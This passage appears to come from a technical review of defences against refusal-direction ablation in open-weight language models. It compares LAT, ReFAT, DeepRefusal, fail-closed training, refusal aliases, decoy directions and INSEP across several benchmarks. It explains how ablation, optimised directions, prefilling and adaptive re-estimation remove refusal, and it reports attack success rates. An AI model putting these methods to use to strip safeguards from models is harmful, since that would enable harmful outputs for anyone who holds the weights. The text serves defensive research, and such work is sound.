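where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual requests. A positive correlation makes the standard error smaller. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally, because it gives a more sensitive test without any new data.

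The 3.46-point gap could become statistically significant if the two models' results were paired by request. The correlation between their results, $\rho$, would have to be above about 0.47, which means the models would have to differ on fewer than about 85 of the 520 requests. They would differ on about 158 if their results were uncorrelated. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, and these two share almost all their weights, so the gap may be real. Checking would require the result for each request, which Abbas and colleagues have not published.

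The intervals could also be too narrow because the AdvBench requests may overlap in subject and wording, and related questions each add less information than independent ones. The paper reports no adjustment for this. Miller found that adjusting for related groups of questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

### What might make LAT's vector stronger

Abbas and colleagues think LAT's vector is strong because the perturbations taught the model a more comprehensive representation of refusal. They see the vector's success on the other two models as support for this idea.

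Removing the LAT model's vector from the baseline model eliminated more refusals than removing the baseline's own vector, even though the baseline never went through LAT. The baseline's refusals must therefore already have depended on something that its own difference in means captured poorly. LAT may have taught its model a richer representation of refusal, as the researchers propose, or it may have left the representation mostly unchanged and made it easier to measure. For example, if LAT made the model represent the topics and wording of AdvBench and Alpaca prompts more similarly, the difference in means would include less that is irrelevant to refusal.

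A less interesting possibility is that removing LAT's vector makes more replies invalid. The share of invalid replies in each cell of the table would help rule this out. Abbas and colleagues only removed vectors, so it would also help to add LAT's vector to the activations on harmless requests and see whether it causes refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did with theirs.

The proposed explanation also does not account for why the LAT model still refuses more than the other two when the same vector is removed from all three. If refusal is more concentrated in the LAT model, removing a good vector should leave less of it behind. Perhaps the LAT model's large second component carries some refusal that survives ablation. The LAT model may also have a stronger refusal signal, or it may have been more inclined to refuse from the start. The experiments cannot separate these possibilities.

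### Limits of the study

The most important missing figures are the refusal rates before ablation. The baseline probably refused nearly everything, since Arditi and colleagues report a 0.0% success rate for direct harmful requests to the same model, but training the two adapters could have changed the refusal rate. When Casper and colleagues applied their method to Llama-2-7B-chat, they first fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, then ran adversarial training on another 10,000 desirable ones. Abbas and colleagues may have weakened refusal before ablation if they kept the first stage, or strengthened it if they trained only on desirable replies. In either case, the refusal rate after ablation would reflect both the ablation and a difference that existed before it.

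This is harder to resolve because there is no model fine-tuned without an adversary for comparison. The embedding AT model also refused more than the baseline model when the same vector was removed from both, by 3.66 points with the baseline's vector and 2.88 with LAT's. Neither difference is statistically clear, but both are in the same direction as LAT's gains and about half as large. Some of LAT's apparent benefit could come from the additional fine-tuning that both the LAT and embedding AT models received. A control trained under random perturbations, like the one Casper and colleagues used, would also have shown whether the perturbations had to be adversarial.

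The absolute rates may depend heavily on whether the researchers used a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. After Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction in Llama-2-7B-chat, the model complied with 22.6% or 79.9% of harmful requests, depending on whether the test included its default system prompt. That difference is several times larger than any in the table. Abbas and colleagues don't report whether they used a system prompt, and the three models might rank differently with and without one.

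They also never removed embedding AT's vector from the other two models. In their discussion, they describe LAT as more robust to vectors from both less sophisticated training methods, including embedding AT, but the experiments support this only for the baseline's vector. Embedding AT's vector would probably have removed fewer refusals, given how weak it was on its own model, but this is a guess.

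The results also can't show how well LAT's vector transfers more widely. The paper describes it as "more universally applicable", but all three models are versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, and two of them differ from it only by an adapter. AdvBench supplied both the harmful prompts used to compute the vectors and four fifths of the test requests. The researchers don't give separate results for the 100 new requests.

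Abbas and colleagues appear to have trained each variant only once. Their confidence intervals reflect the choice of requests, not variation between training runs. Brugere and colleagues later trained Gemma-2-2B with targeted LAT three times and scored each resulting model from 0 to 1 for safety and usefulness combined. The mean was 0.36 with a standard error of 0.18, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. They used a different model and form of LAT, but variation of roughly that size could reverse a difference of five or six points between two models trained once each.

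## Tests on other models and defences that target the direction itself

Abbas and colleagues tested versions of a single model from 2023. In November 2026, Brugere and colleagues published a much larger comparison of seven defences, including LAT, on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each defence three times per model and attacked the resulting models in five ways. Four of the attacks remove directions from the model: plain ablation of the difference in means, the same ablation with an offset, ablation of several local directions, and an automated search over forms of ablation. The fifth, prefilling, forces the reply to begin with words of agreement.

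Brugere and colleagues estimated the direction separately for each defended model, so their test corresponds to the comparison in which Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own vector. They used a classifier to score replies rather than counting refusals. Each reply got a harm score from 0 to 1 for how far it complied with a harmful request, so lower is safer. Gibberish and evasion also score low, so they separately measured how often each model wrote coherently, answered the question and refused harmless requests.

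### LAT on eight models

This benchmark uses targeted LAT and perturbs the embeddings and four hidden layers (8, 16, 24 and 30). Abbas and colleagues used untargeted LAT at layer 4 only. Brugere and colleagues list the same four hidden layers for every model, but Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so its perturbations must have been different.

The table gives harm scores after plain ablation. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the LAT model refused. These requests often resemble harmful ones.

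| Model | Harm with LAT | Harm undefended | Harmless requests refused with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | .003 | .452 | 87% |
| OLMo-2-1B | .206 | .320 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | .299 | .121 | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | .713 | .720 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .608 | .801 | 8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | .282 | .484 | 12% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | .565 | .097 | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | .813 | .647 | 10% |
| **Mean** | **.436** | **.455** | |

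On average, LAT made almost no difference to harm. It lowered harm on five models, though by only .007 on Mistral-7B, and raised it on three. The largest reduction was on Llama-3.2-1B, which after LAT refused nearly everything and addressed the question in only 27% of its replies. Excluding that model, mean harm was .498 with LAT and .456 with no defence.

LAT did far better against prefilling, where it cut mean harm from .339 to .003. Prefilling pushes the model towards a harmful reply much as the adversary in targeted LAT does, which may explain the gain. LAT also cut harm from .462 to .043 under ablation with an offset, and Brugere and colleagues don't explain why this result differs from the one for plain ablation. Across all five attacks, mean harm fell from .499 to .225. But someone who has the weights can choose which attack to use, and the automated search still reached .506.

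The benchmark supports the conclusion that LAT gives little dependable protection against removal of a model's own refusal vector. It does not test the other findings of Abbas and colleagues, because Brugere and colleagues neither measured the geometry of the LAT models nor transferred vectors between models.

### Where LAT did better

Coalson and Hong (2026) got better results from LAT in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They ablated two directions in turn: the usual difference in means, and a direction found by optimising its effect on refusal. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (the percentage of 200 harmful requests that drew a harmful reply) for the first direction and then the second. The last two columns are defences described later.

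| Model | Undefended | Embedding AT | Targeted LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.5 / 63.5 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 7.0 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.0 / 93.0 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 17.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.0 / 93.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0 / 44.0 | 0.0 / 25.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 9.0 / 6.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

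LAT looks like a strong defence in the Llama-2-7B row, which is the closest to the original experiment. However, the LAT model complied with only 10% of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 72% for the undefended model. Some of its robustness may just come from refusing more readily.

With embedding AT, the difference in means is the less effective of the two directions on all four models in the table, but with LAT it is the more effective on three of the four. This resembles the earlier puzzling result from Abbas and colleagues, in which embedding AT produced a weak refusal vector and LAT a strong one. The parallel is only suggestive, because the forms of training differ and it assumes that Coalson and Hong computed both directions separately for each defended model. But it is a reason to suspect that embedding AT does more to make the refusal direction hard to estimate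 by the usual method than to protect refusal.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested LAT on six models and measured compliance with 250 harmless prompts of the same misleading kind.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, LAT | Harmless prompts answered, undefended | Harmless prompts answered, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% | 6.8% | 94.8% | 20.8% |
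| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 4.2% | 94.0% | 63.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 59.2% | 96.8% | 84.4% |

LAT protected five of the six models against ablation, but it also led to many refusals of harmless requests. Ablation still worked on GLM-4-9B, the model that stayed most willing to answer. LAT's best result was on Gemma-2-9B, which kept its conversational quality. Coalson and Hong also measured an attack success rate of zero on that model.

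LAT's results on Mistral-7B depend heavily on the training set-up. Muhamed and colleagues measured a success rate of 4.2% after LAT, while Brugere and colleagues measured a harm score of .713. The two scales differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Muhamed and colleagues tried several training configurations for each defence, whereas Brugere and colleagues used the published defaults.

### Training refusal to survive ablation

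Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ReFAT in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. ReFAT ablates the current refusal direction from the activations on harmful prompts, rather than searching for a damaging perturbation as LAT does, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the direction as the weights change, and it applies the ablation only part of the time so that the model also learns to refuse when the direction is intact.

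Yu and colleagues reported that ReFAT made three models more robust. But in Brugere and colleagues' benchmark it did worse than no defence, with a mean harm score of .586 over the five attacks, compared with .499 without a defence. One possible reason is that Brugere and colleagues had no public code and reimplemented ReFAT from the paper. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its reported results.

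Muhamed and colleagues tested a released ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. Ablation succeeded on only 4.4% of harmful requests, but the model answered 60.4% of the misleading harmless prompts, down from 94.8%. When they trained other models with ReFAT themselves, ablation succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests for three of them but on more than half for Mistral-7B and GLM-4-9B. ReFAT can work, but its results are hard to reproduce with a new model or a new implementation.

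DeepRefusal, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie et al., 2025), is a similar defence. It trains the model with the refusal direction ablated at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and also trains it against prefilled replies. Coalson and Hong found that it resisted ablation of the difference-in-means direction better than LAT on three of four models, but attacks using the optimised direction still succeeded 37.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B.

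Coalson and Hong object that both methods protect refusal against the loss of one direction at a time. The model may then encode refusal in a new direction that is just as vulnerable as the old one. They cite Abbas and colleagues, among others, as evidence that refusal already involves several directions, but note that the extra directions don't provide a backup if removing one still disables refusal. The same caution applies to the second large component in the LAT model.

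Their alternative, fail-closed training, works in rounds. Each round finds a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model, adds it to the list of directions found so far, and trains the model to refuse with the whole list removed. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first $k$ directions, training on harmful prompts replaces each activation $h$ with

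$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h.$$

On harmless prompts there is no ablation, and training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

After ten rounds of training on Llama-3-8B, Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions together, and attack success rose from 0% to only 1%. They also trained a version that ablated only the newest direction in each round. That version learned several directions that could each cause refusal, but removing all ten raised attack success to 97%. This is good evidence that a model can't use other directions to refuse when some are removed unless it is trained to do so.

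Averaged over four models and both kinds of direction, ablation succeeded on 2.5% of requests with fail-closed training and 22.4% with LAT. Fail-closed training also made most models refuse more harmless prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, compliance with the 50 misleading harmless prompts fell from 100% to 76%. Prefilling still succeeded more than 80% of the time on Llama-3-8B after fail-closed training. Fail-closed training needs less computation than LAT, with about two forward and two backward passes per weight update instead of eleven of each.

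### Misleading the estimate

Another strategy leaves refusal in place and makes its direction harder to find. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the matrices that write to the residual stream. If $W$ is such a matrix, the rows of $R$ are the main refusal directions in its output, and the rows of $A$ are short random vectors, the edited matrix is

$$\tilde{W} = W + (A - R)^{\top} R W.$$

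The $R$ term deletes the refusal part of the output, and the $A$ term writes random "aliases" in its place. Later layers would no longer process the signal correctly, so Truong also corrects the matrices that read from the residual stream.

Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher for stronger refusal. With the aliases, the score after ablation rose from 5.7 to 7.8 on Llama-3-8B and from −16.0 to −1.3 on Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's score was still well below the unablated model's 7.1. The edit also cut Gemma's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems from 56% to 34%. Brugere and colleagues, who again had to reimplement the method, found that harm scores were low but replies were often incoherent. On Gemma-2-2B, only 17% of replies answered the question.

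Muhamed and colleagues add a false signal. They rewrite a few neurons in the MLPs so that, when an activation has a component $a$ along the refusal direction, each neuron writes

$$s\,\beta a^2 \sigma(\beta a)\, u, \qquad u \perp \hat{r},$$

where $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength, $u$ is the decoy direction, and $\sigma$ is a smooth switch that goes from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones. Harmful prompts have large positive $a$, so they get a large decoy component. The difference in means then points mostly along $u$.

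In the toy plane, the refusal signal has length 5 along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the decoy adds 10 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). The difference in means becomes (3, 4) + (−8, 6) = (−5, 10), which is about 63 degrees from the refusal direction. If an activation contains the refusal signal without the decoy, removing its component along this difference leaves 80% of the signal.

The decoy has to be nonlinear for this to work. If it were always proportional to the refusal signal, the two would point along one combined direction and ablation would remove both. With the squared term, the proportions change from prompt to prompt, so a single vector cannot match them all. When Muhamed and colleagues tried a linear decoy on Llama-3-8B, ablation succeeded 92% of the time.

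The nonlinear decoy cut attack success on Llama-3-8B from 85.1% to 1.8%. It takes about two minutes of optimisation on one GPU and reduces ability only slightly, with MMLU falling from 68.1% to 66.8%. It is weakest against an attacker who re-estimates the refusal direction after each ablation, which raised attack success to as much as 65%. Trained defences share this weakness, since attack success reached 58% against the best of them in the same test.

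### Making the two groups overlap

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues themselves propose, reduces the difference that ablation relies on. Let $p$ be an activation's component along the current refusal direction. INSEP trains an adapter to lower the separability of harmful prompts $U$ and harmless prompts $S$,

$$d = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p] + \mathrm{Var}_S[p]}.$$

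If the two groups' averages are 5 apart and each group has a variance of 1, then $d$ = 25/2 = 12.5. Shrinking every activation by the same factor leaves $d$ unchanged, so the model has to make the groups overlap to lower $d$. At each step, the program trains on the prompts that are still easiest to separate.

A model could also make the groups overlap by losing the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. To prevent this, the training loss rewards the model for reproducing its original refusals and its original answers to harmless prompts. It also rewards refusal after an affirmative opening. The model must then represent refusal in some form that the difference in means doesn't capture.

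Under plain ablation, mean harm was .080 with INSEP, .436 with LAT and .455 with no defence. INSEP's mean over all five attacks was .083. The share of harmless requests refused rose most on Phi-4, from 10% to 22%. INSEP protected Mistral-7B least, with a harm score of .318 after ablation.

Brugere and colleagues rank their own method first in a benchmark they designed, so the ranking calls for some caution. The prompts they used to estimate refusal directions also largely overlap INSEP's training prompts. To check whether this overlap affected the results, they estimated the direction from an unrelated collection of prompts on Llama-3.2-1B, and harm was still only .033, against .489 undefended. They did not test a direction optimised on the defended model. This omission could be serious, because on Llama-3-8B such a direction was much more effective than the difference in means against both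 DeepRefusal and fail-closed training.

### Why separating the groups differs from removing refusal

INSEP does not make harmful and harmless prompts indistinguishable. Brugere and colleagues compared the difference in means with the best linear separator,

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which prompts vary a lot anyway. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt lies further along the direction than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

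| Llama-3.2-1B | Direction | AUC | Harm after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Difference in means | .997 | .540 |
| Undefended | Best linear separator | 1.000 | .395 |
| INSEP | Difference in means | .488 | .032 |
| INSEP | Best linear separator | .999 | .036 |

In the undefended model, removing the direction that better separates the groups of prompts has less effect on refusal than removing the other direction. After INSEP, the same kind of direction still separates the groups almost perfectly, but removing it has little effect on refusal. Brugere and colleagues think this direction reflects what the prompts are about, because it already separates them at the first layer, before the model has done any processing related to refusal.

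Resistance to ablation doesn't imply resistance to further training. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned the defended versions of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. The harm score was .717 with INSEP, .790 with LAT and .727 with no defence. Truong notes that aliases are useless if the unprotected weights are already public, because an attacker can start from those. The same is true of all the defences here, so developers would have to apply them before a model's first release.
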